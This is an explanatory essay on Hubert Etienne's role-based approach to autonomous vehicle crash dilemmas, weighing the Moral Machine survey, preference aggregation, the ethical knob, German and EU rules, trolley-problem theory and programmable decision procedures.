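# Hubert Etienne's role-based approach to autonomous vehicle crash dilemmas

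## Crash dilemmas and the survey method Etienne rejects

Hubert Etienne is a French philosopher who works on the ethics of artificial intelligence. In *A practical role-based approach for autonomous vehicle moral dilemmas* (*Big Data and Society*, 2022), he argues that legislators should set rules in advance for how driverless cars act in unavoidable crashes, and should base those rules on people's rights.

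An autonomous vehicle (AV) drives itself without human supervision. In a crash dilemma, every action open to the vehicle seriously harms someone. For example, the brakes fail, and the car can either hit a pedestrian or swerve into a wall and kill its passenger. Human drivers face such dilemmas too, but they mostly react by reflex. Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair (2024) point out in *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* that engineers can instead program an AV's reaction long beforehand. Someone therefore has to choose that reaction. A rule programmed in advance to determine how a vehicle acts in a crash dilemma is called an ethical setting.

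Philippa Foot introduced the trolley problem in 1967. In its best-known form, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can pull a lever to divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead. Five deaths are worse than one, but whoever pulls the lever kills someone who would otherwise have lived. Replacing the trolley with a car and the bystander with a programmer gives a simple crash dilemma.

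### The Moral Machine

In June 2016 a team based largely at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) put such cases to the public on a website called the Moral Machine. As Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) explain in *The Moral Machine Experiment*, each round consists of 13 dilemmas. In each dilemma, an AV's brakes have failed, and the visitor clicks on the preferable of two pictured outcomes. The car either stays on course and kills one group or swerves and kills another. Each group has one to five members drawn from 20 characters, including a baby, a pregnant woman, a male athlete, a homeless person and a dog.

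One dilemma in each round is completely random. The other twelve include two for each of six contrasts: humans against pets, more lives against fewer, young against old, women against men, fit against unfit, and high social status against low. In all of these, the software also varies whether the car has to swerve to spare a given group, whether one group is inside the car, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. These nine factors give about 26 million possible dilemmas.

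Awad and colleagues report that 2.3 million people took part in the experiment and made 39.61 million decisions. Some accounts give 1.3 million people instead, including *When AI Ethics Goes Astray* (Rigley, 2022), a summary of Etienne's paper of the same title. That figure probably comes from a smaller set of the website's data, covering 1,303,778 people, which a separate team used for a voting system, so 2.3 million is the figure to use for the experiment itself.

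Awad and colleagues measured how much each factor mattered by computing its average marginal component effect. For age, they looked at dilemmas that set young characters against elderly ones. The effect is the probability that visitors spared the young minus the probability that they spared the elderly, averaged over everything else in the scenarios. It came to 0.49. Because exactly one side survives each of these dilemmas, the two probabilities add up to 1 and work out to about 0.745 and 0.255, which means visitors spared the young roughly three times in four.

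Such a number does not show how preferences vary among visitors. The effect would be about the same whether three quarters of visitors always saved the child and the rest never did, or every visitor saved the child three times in four. The number also does not measure what a life is worth, so if people spare a child three times as often, it does not follow that the child counts for three times as much.

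The largest effects were for sparing humans over pets (0.58), more lives over fewer (0.51) and the young over the old (0.49). The effects for sparing people who cross legally over jaywalkers and for sparing people of higher social status were both 0.35. Effects were small for sparing the fit (0.16), women (0.12) and pedestrians over passengers (0.10), and for staying on course (0.06). The strength of these preferences varied between regions. For example, the preference for the young was much weaker in a cluster of countries that includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and stronger in a cluster made up largely of Latin American countries.

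### From answers to a rule

Awad and colleagues thought policymakers should know what the public thinks, because ethicists' solutions would be useless if citizens disliked them enough to stay away from AVs. They did not say that policymakers must follow public opinion.

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) went further in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, building a program that turns survey answers into a decision. Their team shared several members with the first. They used preference aggregation, which means deriving a rule by combining many people's answers about what should happen. Their method has four steps.

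They began by collecting 18,254,285 choices between pairs of outcomes from the Moral Machine, then fitted a model to each voter. They described each outcome with a list of 23 numbers, *x*, recording how many characters of each type die, how many die in total, whether they are passengers or pedestrians, and whether they were crossing legally. Each voter has a matching list of weights, *β*. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results gives a score, *β·x*, for how acceptable that voter finds the outcome. The model allows for some randomness, so the probability that a voter prefers outcome *x* to outcome *z* is Φ(*β·x* − *β·z*), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the probability approaches 1 as the score of *x* rises further above that of *z*. They chose the weights that make the voter's actual choices most likely.

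The third step averages the weights of all 1.3 million voters into a single list. In the last step, a car facing a crash dilemma scores each available outcome with the averaged weights and chooses the one with the highest score. Noothigattu and colleagues intended the method only for cases that neither engineering nor existing law can settle.

In an invented example, the averaged weight is −1.0 for a girl's death and −0.6 for an elderly man's, and no other factors count. The car would kill one elderly man to spare the girl, but it would kill the girl to spare two elderly men, because their deaths would total −1.2. The weights make age and numbers exchangeable at a fixed rate, and they do the same for gender, fitness and profession.

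Noothigattu and colleagues proved that, within this model, the outcome with the highest averaged score wins or ties for first place under any voting rule that treats all voters alike, treats all outcomes alike, and never penalises an outcome for moving up in somebody's ranking. Most familiar voting rules meet these conditions, so the result does not depend on which of them the designers choose.

The evidence that the system reflects what people want is weaker than the mathematics behind it. In a test on 3,000 two-option dilemmas, the averaged weights picked the same winner as a vote among the individual voter models 98.2% of the time, but this compares one part of the model with another. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows what the 1.3 million people would have chosen in a new dilemma. The individual models are also rough. In a simulation with 30 answers per voter, the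 system found the right winner 84.3% of the time, but the real voters had given only about 14 answers each.

Researchers are still pursuing the idea. Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025), in *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions*, asked 89 Dutch university students to choose between possible AV actions in 24 scenarios. An ethical goal function is a formula that scores each action by its weighted features, much as the voting system does. The features were physical harm, psychological harm, environmental harm, legality, a person's responsibility for causing the danger, and "fair innings", meaning whether someone has had the chance to live a full life. The formula leaves out gender and social status, but fair innings indirectly brings age back in. The fitted formula predicted 63.8% of choices. Gros and colleagues present the work as a proof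 of concept and want to keep updating the weights as people's views change, but 89 students are a small sample for estimating societal preferences.

### Etienne's objections

Etienne attacked this line of work before he offered an alternative. In *When AI Ethics Goes Astray*, Etienne (2020) warned against using the Moral Machine to decide what cars should do and against the approach behind it. In the abstract of an Oxford talk with the same title, he called that approach "deeply incompatible with a moral investigation". He also described theories of computational social choice, the field that designs voting systems like the one above, as a great danger to democracies. Rigley sets out the argument in more detail.

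Etienne's objection starts from the fact that the Moral Machine began as a description of what people believe, which does not by itself justify any rule about what to do. To get from "most respondents would spare the young" to "cars should spare the young", one needs a further premise, roughly that majority opinion makes a rule right or at least legitimate.

This objection applies only partly to Awad and colleagues, since they disclaimed the inference. Noothigattu and colleagues do need the premise, and they argue that where ethicists cannot agree on the true principles, an approximation that society agrees on will have to do. But people who answer 13 questions alone at their computers have not agreed on anything, and the averaged weights may not match the views of even one voter. If half the public cared only about how many people died and the other half only about who was obeying the law,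 the average would be a compromise that nobody had proposed or defended. In Rigley's account, Etienne makes the related point that people settle moral questions by reasoning and debating, and that they have a right to their own opinions, which a tally does not take into account.

There is still a case for asking the public. The philosopher John Harris made a similar complaint about the Moral Machine, and Paulo and colleagues answer that democratic lawmaking may draw on majority preferences as long as the resulting law respects constitutional rights. They add that, on the available evidence, professional philosophers' moral intuitions are no more reliable than anyone else's. That seems right, but it makes survey results only one thing for a legislature to consider, a much smaller role than they have in the voting system.

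Etienne also objects that the respondents were disproportionately tech-savvy, that nothing guaranteed their clicks expressed what they sincerely thought was right, and that they reacted at first sight instead of reasoning. Rigley quotes his argument that "aggregating individual uninformed beliefs does not produce any common reasoned knowledge".

Awad and colleagues concede that their respondents selected themselves and may not match the population of any country. But 492,921 users also filled in a survey about themselves, and no preference reversed direction when these users were split by age, gender, income, education, politics or religion. Reweighting the sample by these traits would probably change the size of the effects more than their direction, though it could not correct for whatever drew people to the site.

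Haste is the more serious problem. Noothigattu and colleagues expect much of the noise from careless answers to cancel out in the averaging. Averaging does cancel random mistakes, but it does not remove a bias that most respondents share, and one would expect such a bias in snap judgments about the old or the poor. But the method does not require hasty voters. Some of the same researchers helped a Pittsburgh charity allocate donated food by learning from a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and staff. Many of them answered up to 100 questions each, and the resulting models predicted their choices with roughly 90% accuracy. Etienne's objection about haste therefore counts heavily against the Moral Machine's data but much less against preference aggregation in general.

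Etienne and Cova (2024) argue in *The more they think, the less they want* that studying people's attitudes to AVs could help shape those attitudes.

The last complaint about the survey is that it let people use morally irrelevant traits such as age, gender and social status to choose who dies. Unlike the others, this complaint depends on the moral assumption that these traits are irrelevant, and many respondents evidently thought that age mattered.

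Etienne's 2020 paper goes well beyond the survey. According to Rigley, he opposed letting AVs make ethical decisions at all, because a machine is not a moral agent and the chain of responsibility breaks when it decides. He also rejected the argument that AVs deserve favourable regulation because they would save lives. He said that the money could feed the starving, and that AVs would kill different people from those human drivers would have killed, so they would save different people and not, strictly, more. Rigley finds this half of the paper less compelling, and it is hard to disagree, since 100 road deaths in place of 1,000 would be fewer deaths, whoever the victims were.

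### Giving people a third option

Researchers can test part of the complaint about irrelevant traits. Moral Machine respondents could not answer that gender or age should make no difference, so they may have picked victims by such traits only because they had to pick somehow.

Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested this on 2,352 people in the United States and Britain. One group had to choose whom a car should kill, as on the website. The other could also answer that the car should treat both sides equally. Of those forced to choose between men and women, 87.7% saved the women. When equal treatment was an option, 97.9% chose it. According to figures that Paulo and colleagues take from the study's supplement, 96.1% of those forced to choose between children and elderly people saved the children, but when equal treatment was an option, 77.3% chose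 it and only 22.2% saved the children.

In their 2020 reply, Awad and colleagues objected that the first two answers mentioned killing and the third did not, which made it sound harmless. They argued that it could as fairly have been described as killing children and elderly people indiscriminately. Bigman and Gray had anticipated this objection. In a second study, with 843 Americans, the third answer was that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering their personal features. Support for equal treatment of young and old fell to 61.1%, but support stayed at 92.6% for gender and 84.7% for social status. The wording therefore affected how many people chose equal treatment, but it did not create the preference for it.

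The reply also reported new data from sliders that Moral Machine users could adjust after a round, one for each of the nine factors, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. Among the 585,531 users who moved at least one slider, the strong preferences for humans, for more lives, for the young and for the lawful all remained. The exception was social status, where people whose choices had favoured executives over the homeless put the slider in the middle. Awad and colleagues took this as a sign of a bias that users would not want a car to act on. The test is weakened, though, because each slider started at the position implied by the user's own earlier answers, and people may be reluctant to contradict themselves, as Paulo and colleagues suggest.

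It was also unclear what "equally" meant to the people who chose it, since a car that ignores age still has to hit someone. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, therefore replaced the vague third answer with a definite procedure: stay on course, choose at random, or alternate between the two kinds of victim. Their 102 participants chose the impartial procedure 89.5% of the time for gender and 73.5% for status. For age they chose it only 41.2% of the time, and otherwise saved the child. The sample is small, but the pattern fits the earlier results. The apparent wish for cars that discriminate by gender or status is largely due to surveys that left out an impartial option, while the wish to save children is more likely to persist when that option is offered.

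These results give Etienne only limited support. Many people still choose by age, which he considers irrelevant, even when offered an alternative, so he needs a moral argument to show that they are wrong. His first objection to surveys also applies to the results that favour him, because a majority for ignoring gender can no more justify an ethical setting than a majority for saving women can.

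## Who should set the rules: users or legislators

In his 2022 article, Etienne first asks who should choose an AV's ethical settings. He rejects models that leave the choice to users and wants legislators to fix common settings.

In the abstract, Etienne calls two user-choice models absurd, "switch of control" and "adaptative preferences", but he does not define either. Judging only from the labels, the first probably means that the car hands the steering back to a human when a crash is imminent, and the second probably means settings that match the user's own values. Social theorists usually use "adaptive preferences" for desires that people have adjusted to what they can get, but that sense would not describe a way of choosing settings.

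On this reading, switch of control is easy to reject. A passenger who had been reading or dozing would get the wheel a second or two before impact, which would lose the advantage of programming a reaction in advance. Some passengers, such as children, could not drive at all. The arrangement would at least leave a human to hold responsible, but there is little point in blaming someone for failing at a task hardly anyone could perform.

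Settings that match the user's values are harder to dismiss, because users could choose them at leisure.

### The ethical knob

The most developed proposal of this kind is *The Ethical Knob* (Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor, 2017), which describes a control with three modes. In altruistic mode, the car always sacrifices its passengers to save people outside. In egoistic mode, it always saves its passengers. In impartial mode, it gives every life equal importance and minimises the number of deaths.

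Suppose a car carrying one passenger can either stay on course and kill a pedestrian or swerve and kill the passenger. It stays on course in egoistic mode and swerves in altruistic mode. In impartial mode, it follows a default or chooses at random, because one person dies either way. If several pedestrians were in the way, a car in impartial mode would also swerve.

The outcomes of real crashes are uncertain, so Contissa and colleagues also describe a knob that turns continuously. The user gives the passenger's life a weight *x* between 0 and 1, and a third party's life gets 1 − *x*. The car multiplies each weight by the probability of that person's death and takes the action with the lower result. Suppose *x* is 0.6, swerving would kill the passenger with probability 0.5, and staying on course would kill a pedestrian with probability 0.9. Swerving scores 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 and staying on course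 scores 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, so the car swerves. If the pedestrian's risk were 0.7, staying on course would score 0.28 and the car would not swerve, although it would have with equal weights.

Contissa and colleagues' main argument for the knob is legal. Many legal systems have a state-of-necessity defence, which can protect people who harm someone else to escape a present danger that they did not cause and could not otherwise avoid, provided the harm is proportionate to the danger. A human driver who stays on course to save his own life can often rely on this defence. A programmer is in no danger, so it is doubtful whether the defence covers one who decides in advance that a pedestrian should die. With the knob, the person whose life is at stake is again the one who chooses. Responsibility returns to the user, and the manufacturer only has to ensure that the car carries out the user's choice.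 They add that people may accept AVs more readily if they can choose settings that fit their convictions, and that users could change the settings when, say, a child is on board.

This should have some appeal for Etienne, who complained in 2020 that the chain of responsibility breaks when a machine decides. Contissa and colleagues hold that a user who sets the knob in advance cannot rely on the difference between killing and letting die, because the setting is a deliberate choice either way. Yet they think the necessity defence may survive, though the user might still have to pay compensation. This is a weak point in their legal argument, because no danger is present when the user turns the knob, and a driver with a second to react has an excuse that the user lacks.

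The knob also leaves users less choice than it first seems to. If the car must hit either several pedestrians or one passer-by, and its passenger is safe either way, the setting makes no difference, and Contissa and colleagues would have every car minimise deaths. They also want regulation or case law to limit how selfish a setting may be. In their extreme example, a user values his own life 99 times as much as anyone else's. Swerving carries a 2% risk of killing him, and staying on course is certain to kill a pedestrian. The weighted risk to the user (0.99 × 0.02, or about 0.02) exceeds the weighted risk to the pedestrian (0.01 × 1, or 0.01), so the car stays on course, even though swerving had a 98% chance of killing no one. If legislators must decide which settings are too selfish, they are setting part of the rule.

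### The social dilemma

Users' likely choices are another problem. In *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2016) used online surveys to compare how people think AVs should behave with which AVs they would want for themselves. As Contissa and colleagues summarise the results, respondents were comfortable with cars programmed to minimise deaths, even by sacrificing the passenger, but preferred to ride in cars that protected their passengers. Most wanted other people to use the cars that minimise deaths, and most seemed to disapprove of a law requiring such cars.

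A hypothetical case shows why this is a dilemma and not just hypocrisy. Suppose every crash involves one passenger and three pedestrians, and each of the four people is equally likely to be the passenger. If all cars are impartial, the passenger dies, and each person's chance of dying is one in four. If all cars are egoistic, the pedestrians die, and the chance is three in four, so everyone is safer with impartial cars. But a buyer's own setting matters only when the buyer is the passenger, and then egoistic mode saves the buyer's life, whatever other people have chosen. If everyone chooses egoistic mode for this reason, everyone's risk is three times what it would be with impartial cars.

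A common rule solves this problem because nobody can opt out of it. Gogoll and Müller made this case in 2016, arguing that a mandatory setting that minimises people's risk of harm in traffic is in society's interest, even if cars must sometimes sacrifice their own passengers. Carmakers are poor candidates for setting the rule, partly because they sell to passengers, and Contissa and colleagues expect competition to push them towards cars that put passengers first. Pedestrians have no say in that market, but they can vote for the legislators who would set a common rule.

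The survey evidence only partly supports Etienne's conclusion, because it gives a reason to have a common rule but does not show which one. The usual argument for the rule also relies on counting deaths, which Etienne does not want to use as a basis for settings. He could instead argue that car owners have no right to decide how much danger other people must bear for their sake, but that is a moral claim that surveys cannot establish.

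A mandatory setting could also cause more deaths than it prevents if people dislike it enough to keep driving themselves and AVs are safer than human drivers. It is uncertain how many people would refuse, since survey respondents were judging cars they had never used. Crash dilemmas should also be rare, and buyers may care more about price and convenience. Etienne can use these surveys without contradicting his criticism of the Moral Machine, because here they serve to predict what people will do, not to decide what is right.

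### German and EU rules

German legislators have already acted, passing a law on autonomous driving in 2021. According to Kirchmair's *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, the trolley problem influenced a German ethics commission's 2017 report, which paved the way for the law.

Section 1e of the Road Traffic Act contains the provisions on crash dilemmas. The government's bill, the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), requires an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce harm. If harm to one legal interest or another is unavoidable, the system must take their importance into account, with the protection of human life as "die höchste Priorität" (the highest priority). If danger to human lives is unavoidable whichever way the car goes, the system must not give those lives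 any further weighting based on personal characteristics ("keine weitere Gewichtung anhand persönlicher Merkmale"). On 20 May 2021, Parliament adopted these clauses unchanged, as the Bundesrat's *Gesetz zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021) records.

The European Union followed with *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers the approval of automated driving systems. When a risk to human life is unavoidable, the system "shall not provide for any weighting on the basis of personal characteristics of humans". The next clause says that the protection of people outside the vehicle "shall not be subordinated to the protection of human life inside", a requirement with no counterpart in the German provisions on accident avoidance.

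Together, these rules exclude much of what the voting system and the knob would allow. A car may not spare a girl because she is young, or an executive because of her status. The EU clause on people outside the vehicle also seems to rule out egoistic mode, but its wording permits both altruistic and impartial modes.

Neither text expressly forbids a car to kill one person to save three, because the number of people in the car's path is not a personal characteristic of any of them. The German requirement to reduce harm might even favour it. Kirchmair writes of the "(non-)regulation" of moral dilemmas in the German act, an apt phrase because manufacturers still have to decide a good deal themselves. Etienne's demand for common settings goes further than a list of forbidden considerations.

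The law leaves no more room for switch of control than for egoistic mode. Under the EU regulation, a vehicle with both manual and fully automated modes may change between them only at a standstill. German law lets passengers deactivate the system, but the car then brings itself to a safe stop instead of giving them control. A human supervisor outside the car can prescribe a manoeuvre, but the car must not carry it out if it would endanger anyone.

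Amendments in 2026 did not change the clauses on weighing lives. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) mainly adds requirements for automated parking. The Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Fünften Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und anderer straßenverkehrsrechtlicher Vorschriften* (2026) changes section 1e only so that vehicles with EU approval can operate in Germany. The Bundestag passed that bill on 26 March 2026, and the late changes to it, listed in the Bundesrat's *Fünftes Gesetz zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und anderer straßenverkehrsrechtlicher Vorschriften* (2026), do not affect section 1e.

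The German rules apply only to vehicles in approved operating areas, and the EU rules only to predefined areas or routes and to automated parking. In 2021 the German government did not expect private citizens to own such vehicles in the foreseeable future, but the knob makes most sense for people who own their cars. Someone who hails a robotaxi for ten minutes could still pick a mode, but would probably give the choice little thought. There is little practical experience to go on, since self-driving systems had not reached the German market on any significant scale by May 2026, according to *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), by the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, the German parliament's research service.

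### A political question

Someone can agree that legislators should decide without agreeing that the question they are answering is moral. Rodríguez-Alcázar, Bermejo-Luque and Molina-Pérez argue in *Do Automated Vehicles Face Moral Dilemmas?* that it is political. They call a question moral when someone asks "What shall I do?" with regard to other people's interests, treating those people as ends in themselves, and political when a community asks "What shall we do?" about its shared ends and the means to achieve them.

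Suppose someone who is late for a meeting could pay to override some of a car's safety features. Whether that person should pay is a moral question, but whether the law should let people alter their cars' algorithms at all is a political one, because it concerns a rule for everybody. The car is part of a transport system that people design for their own purposes, so Rodríguez-Alcázar and colleagues think it is a mistake to picture it as a driver with a conscience.

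They call their view political minimalism. Each community ranks its own ultimate ends, such as safety, freedom and justice, and a law is good politics if it serves those ends. Citizens' moral values still matter to lawmakers, but as social facts about the community. They argue that ethics should not dictate law, partly because people disagree about which moral theory is right, and neither majority intuitions nor professional codes can settle the disagreement.

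Much of this fits Etienne's position. He too wants lawmakers to set the rules, denies that machines are moral agents and refuses to derive a rule from survey majorities. He could also use the argument as a good reply to defenders of the knob. Letting people live by their own values is attractive when the consequences fall on them, but an egoistic setting endangers others, so everyone who uses the road should decide whether to allow it.

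They disagree about what should guide the legislators. Etienne wants the rules to rest on rights. For Rodríguez-Alcázar and colleagues, respect for rights counts politically only to the extent that it is among a community's ends or helps to achieve them. If a community ranked saving the most lives above all else, a law that sacrificed one bystander to save five could be good politics. Surveys could also be used again as evidence of what citizens value, though not as proof of what is right. Rodríguez-Alcázar and colleagues accept that people can still judge such a law morally, but they give neither the moral nor the political point of view general priority. This leaves largely open whether the legislature was entitled to make the law, and Etienne needs rights that limit what a community may choose.

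## How roles and rights would settle a crash

Etienne's 2022 proposal starts by adapting the trolley problem to AVs. This account relies on the abstract, where he rejects choosing a victim by minimising total harm or comparing personal traits, and proposes a rights-based approach instead. His title calls the approach "role-based", but he does not explain in the abstract how roles and rights fit together. Most likely, a person's role in the traffic situation determines their rights against the vehicle. This is a reconstruction from two philosophers he cites, Philippa Foot and Judith Jarvis Thomson.

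### Foot's driver and Thomson's bystander

In the original trolley case, the tram's driver makes the choice, not a bystander. Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, imagined a driver who cannot stop a runaway tram but can steer it onto either of two tracks, one with five workmen on it and the other with one. She compared him with a judge who can stop a mob from killing five hostages only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. Both could save five people by causing one death, yet most people think that the driver should steer towards the one man and that the judge must not frame anybody.

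Foot explains the difference by distinguishing negative duties not to harm people from positive duties to help them. Negative duties are generally stricter. The judge would break a negative duty to fulfil a positive one, which he may not do. The driver will injure someone whatever he does, so his negative duties to the five and to the one conflict, and Foot concludes that he "should do the least injury he can".

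This is awkward for Etienne because a car with failed brakes will kill somebody whichever way it goes, so it resembles the driver more than the judge. Foot's distinction would then lead legislators back to minimising harm. Etienne needs a further principle, and Foot mentions a possible one in passing when she says it may matter whether the victim is "uninvolved in the threatened disaster".

Elizabeth Anscombe questioned whether the number of lives should decide such cases in a short reply printed after Foot's essay. If a doctor gives one patient a scarce drug that could have saved five others, none of the five can say the doctor owed him the drug, so Anscombe thinks the doctor wrongs nobody. On this view, respecting rights does not require rescuing the larger group. But a person run over by a car has a stronger complaint than a patient whom a doctor fails to save, so her argument does not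 settle crash dilemmas.

*Murderer At The Switch* (Mahon, 2021) quotes a 1976 paper in which Thomson asked whether it matters who makes the choice. In her example, the trolley's driver dies of shock, and a passenger called Frank can turn the trolley away from five people and towards one. If Frank does nothing, he kills nobody, though he lets five people die. By Foot's principles, he must therefore leave the trolley alone. Thomson disagreed because she did not believe the difference between a driver and a passenger could matter so much.

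Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, looked for an explanation in rights. She adopted Ronald Dworkin's idea that rights "trump" utilities, so doing more good overall is not enough to justify infringing someone's right. A surgeon therefore may not cut up a healthy visitor to give his organs to five patients. A bystander who turns a trolley also saves the larger number, but he does it by making something that will kill people anyway threaten fewer people. Thomson permits this as long as he does not infringe a serious right to divert the threat, as he would by pushing someone off a footbridge into the trolley's path. She still suspects that the bystander wrongs the person who dies, even when he is permitted to turn the trolley.

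One of Thomson's variations shows how a person's position can create a right. A mayor has put picnic tables on a disused track and invited hospital patients to lunch there, guaranteeing that no trolley will ever come that way. A trolley is now heading for five workmen on the main track, one patient is at the tables, and the mayor is standing by the switch. She thinks the mayor must not turn the trolley, because the patient relied on his promise. Anyone else sitting there because of that promise would have the same right, whatever their age or status. The course handout *Thomson, Killing, Letting Die, and the Trolley Problem* (2022) describes the 1976 version, in which the workmen also know the dangers of the job and earn extra pay for them, so their claim to protection is weaker than the patient's.

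A pavement is rather like that picnic site. The state sets it aside for pedestrians, who walk there because they expect cars to keep off. Legislators who choose ethical settings act for the same state, so they are more like the mayor than like a stranger near a switch. This may be the best argument for connecting roles with rights, but it is not conclusive. No government guarantees that cars will never mount the kerb, and Thomson was surprised that some people would let even the mayor turn the trolley.

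Thomson later became stricter. In a 2008 paper, she gave the bystander the further option of turning the trolley onto himself. She reasoned roughly that someone who would not sacrifice himself may not sacrifice a stranger, and concluded that even an ordinary bystander must not throw the switch. *Thomson's Trolley Problem* argues that this later view is mistaken. The change matters for AVs because her 1985 view can permit a swerve that saves lives but harms someone who was safe, while her 2008 view counts against it.

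### Three senses of role

"Role" could refer to whether a person is already in the car's path or would be in danger only if it swerved. It could also refer to the person's standing under traffic law, such as having the right of way, or to whether they are inside or outside the vehicle. Everyone in a crash has a role in all three senses. For example, someone who runs across the road on red in front of an AV is already in danger, is breaking the law and is outside the vehicle.

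These roles differ from personal traits because people often move between them, as when a passenger at nine o'clock may be a pedestrian at ten. A rule based on roles can therefore treat people differently in a crash without ranking them as people. The Moral Machine varied all three, but only legality had a large effect on visitors' choices.

A hypothetical crash shows how much the outcome depends on which sense legislators choose. A car's brakes fail. If it goes straight, it kills three people crossing on a red light. If it swerves left, it kills one person on the pavement. If it swerves right, it hits a wall and kills its only passenger.

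| Rule | Course | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Minimise deaths | Left or right | One person on the pavement, or the passenger |
| Follow averaged survey weights | Probably right | The passenger |
| Spare the uninvolved, counting the passenger as involved | Right | The passenger |
| Spare the uninvolved, counting the passenger as uninvolved | Straight | Three people crossing |
| Spare those who obeyed traffic law | Straight | Three people crossing |
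| Put outsiders before passengers | Right | The passenger |
| Put passengers before outsiders, then minimise deaths | Left | One person on the pavement |

Minimising deaths rules out going straight but gives no reason to prefer one swerve to the other. A car using survey weights would probably swerve into the wall, because Moral Machine visitors slightly preferred to spare pedestrians. If the passenger were a child and the person on the pavement were eighty, the same car might swerve onto the pavement instead, while the role-based rules would each give the same result as before.

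The person on the pavement is protected by their position relative to the danger, but the passenger's position is unclear. Being inside the machine that has failed suggests that she is involved, although she is safe if the car stays on course, which suggests the opposite. If she is involved, the choice is between people who are already part of the disaster, and the car should hit the wall under Foot's rule of least injury. If she is uninvolved, the car goes straight and three people die.

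Traffic law gives a clearer answer, because only the three people crossing have broken a rule. From the passenger's relation to the vehicle, one could argue either that she should bear the risk because she benefits from the journey, or that the car should protect her because she has entrusted her life to it. Thomson notes that a trolley driver is responsible for the safety of his passengers and of anyone else the trolley might harm, but she does not rank the two groups. A role-based approach therefore rules out none of the three courses until someone specifies which roles count and in what order.

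### Ethical Valence Theory

Engineers and philosophers have worked out procedures detailed enough to program. One is Ethical Valence Theory, which Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2020) present in *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*. They assume every road user has a claim on how the vehicle behaves, which is stronger the worse that person's injury would be. Each person also has a valence, a rank that reflects how far the public accepts giving them priority. In their sample ranking, pedestrians under 18 come first, followed by pedestrians over 65, young passengers, old passengers, other adult pedestrians and other adult passengers.

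A "moral profile" combines claims and valences into a decision. Under risk-averse altruism, the car protects the highest-ranked road user as long as the risk to its passengers is not severe. Under threshold egoism, it protects its passengers as long as the risk to a higher-ranked road user is not severe.

When every available action would endanger someone or break a traffic rule, the car estimates how abruptly each possible collision would change each person's velocity. It multiplies this change by a factor for the person's vulnerability, then averages the result over the ways the manoeuvre might go wrong to get an expected harm. It also checks whether the collision is fast enough to count as severe, using a threshold of 6.94 metres per second for hitting a pedestrian and 7.78 for a frontal crash. The profile then determines whose expected harm the car minimises.

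Evans and colleagues simulated a car with one young and two adult passengers that must hit another car, a young pedestrian or a wall. At 15 metres per second (54 km/h), all three collisions are severe. The altruistic car therefore switches to protecting its own passengers and runs over the pedestrian, while the egoistic car switches to protecting higher-ranked people and hits the wall. At half that speed, hitting the pedestrian or the wall is no longer severe, and the two cars swap choices. This follows from the rules, but few legislators would expect a setting called "altruistic" to run over a young pedestrian at city speed.

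The invented crash has a similarly odd result. Since every option is fatal, the altruistic car tries to protect its passenger. Evans and colleagues allow a small probability that a car ends up on a course next to the one it chose, so the car chooses the course furthest from the wall. If the three courses are the only ones available, it swerves onto the pavement and kills someone who had nothing to do with the emergency.

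A ranking by age would break the German ban on weighing lives by personal characteristics. Evans and colleagues discuss an earlier version of that ban, from the German ethics commission, and suggest that categories such as "cyclist" and "pedestrian", or degrees of vulnerability, might satisfy it. Valences would then be close to roles. But they would still depend on what the public accepts, and designers could choose a different profile, so a new ranking could remove any right a person had.

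A later version comes closer to what Etienne wants. *Automated Driving Without Ethics* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2023) includes a decision rule inspired by John Rawls's theory of justice. The car must keep to the traffic code and must not endanger people who had no part in the dangerous situation, so it may never drive onto the pavement. Among the remaining actions, it reduces the largest expected harm to any one person while keeping everyone else's below a danger threshold. If it cannot keep harms below the threshold, it can use valences to choose. In the invented crash, this rule protects the person on the pavement, and the car uses the valence ranking to choose between the passenger and the people crossing. But Evans and colleagues present the rule alongside utilitarian and egalitarian alternatives, so designers can again choose to leave out protection for uninvolved people.

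### The duty of care

In *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles*, D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues (2022) start from American law instead of public opinion. They argue that traffic codes, court decisions and jury instructions form a social contract for driving. The central duty in this contract is the duty of care, which requires drivers to take reasonable care not to harm other road users. Stanford engineer Chris Gerdes, one of the colleagues, worked on the project with collaborators at Ford, according to Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars*.

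They require the car to maintain its duty of care to every road user, avoid harm, and follow the traffic code, in that order of priority. A car may therefore cross a double yellow line if that is the only way to avoid a collision. It may not breach its duty to one person to resolve a conflict with another, however many people that would save.

To make this programmable, they draw two boundaries around the car. The "duty of care envelope" is the smallest acceptable distance to another road user or object, and it varies with factors such as speed and road surface. The "collision envelope" is close to contact. Anyone or anything that breaches either boundary, or is about to, is an "imminent hazard". The car may do a good deal to avoid hitting the imminent hazard, but it may not bring anyone or anything else inside the duty of care envelope.

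In their example, a pedestrian suddenly steps into the road. If the oncoming lane is empty, the car crosses the line to avoid the pedestrian. If another vehicle is coming, the car stays in its lane, brakes as hard as it can and hits the pedestrian. It does not calculate whether the people in the other vehicle would have survived a collision.

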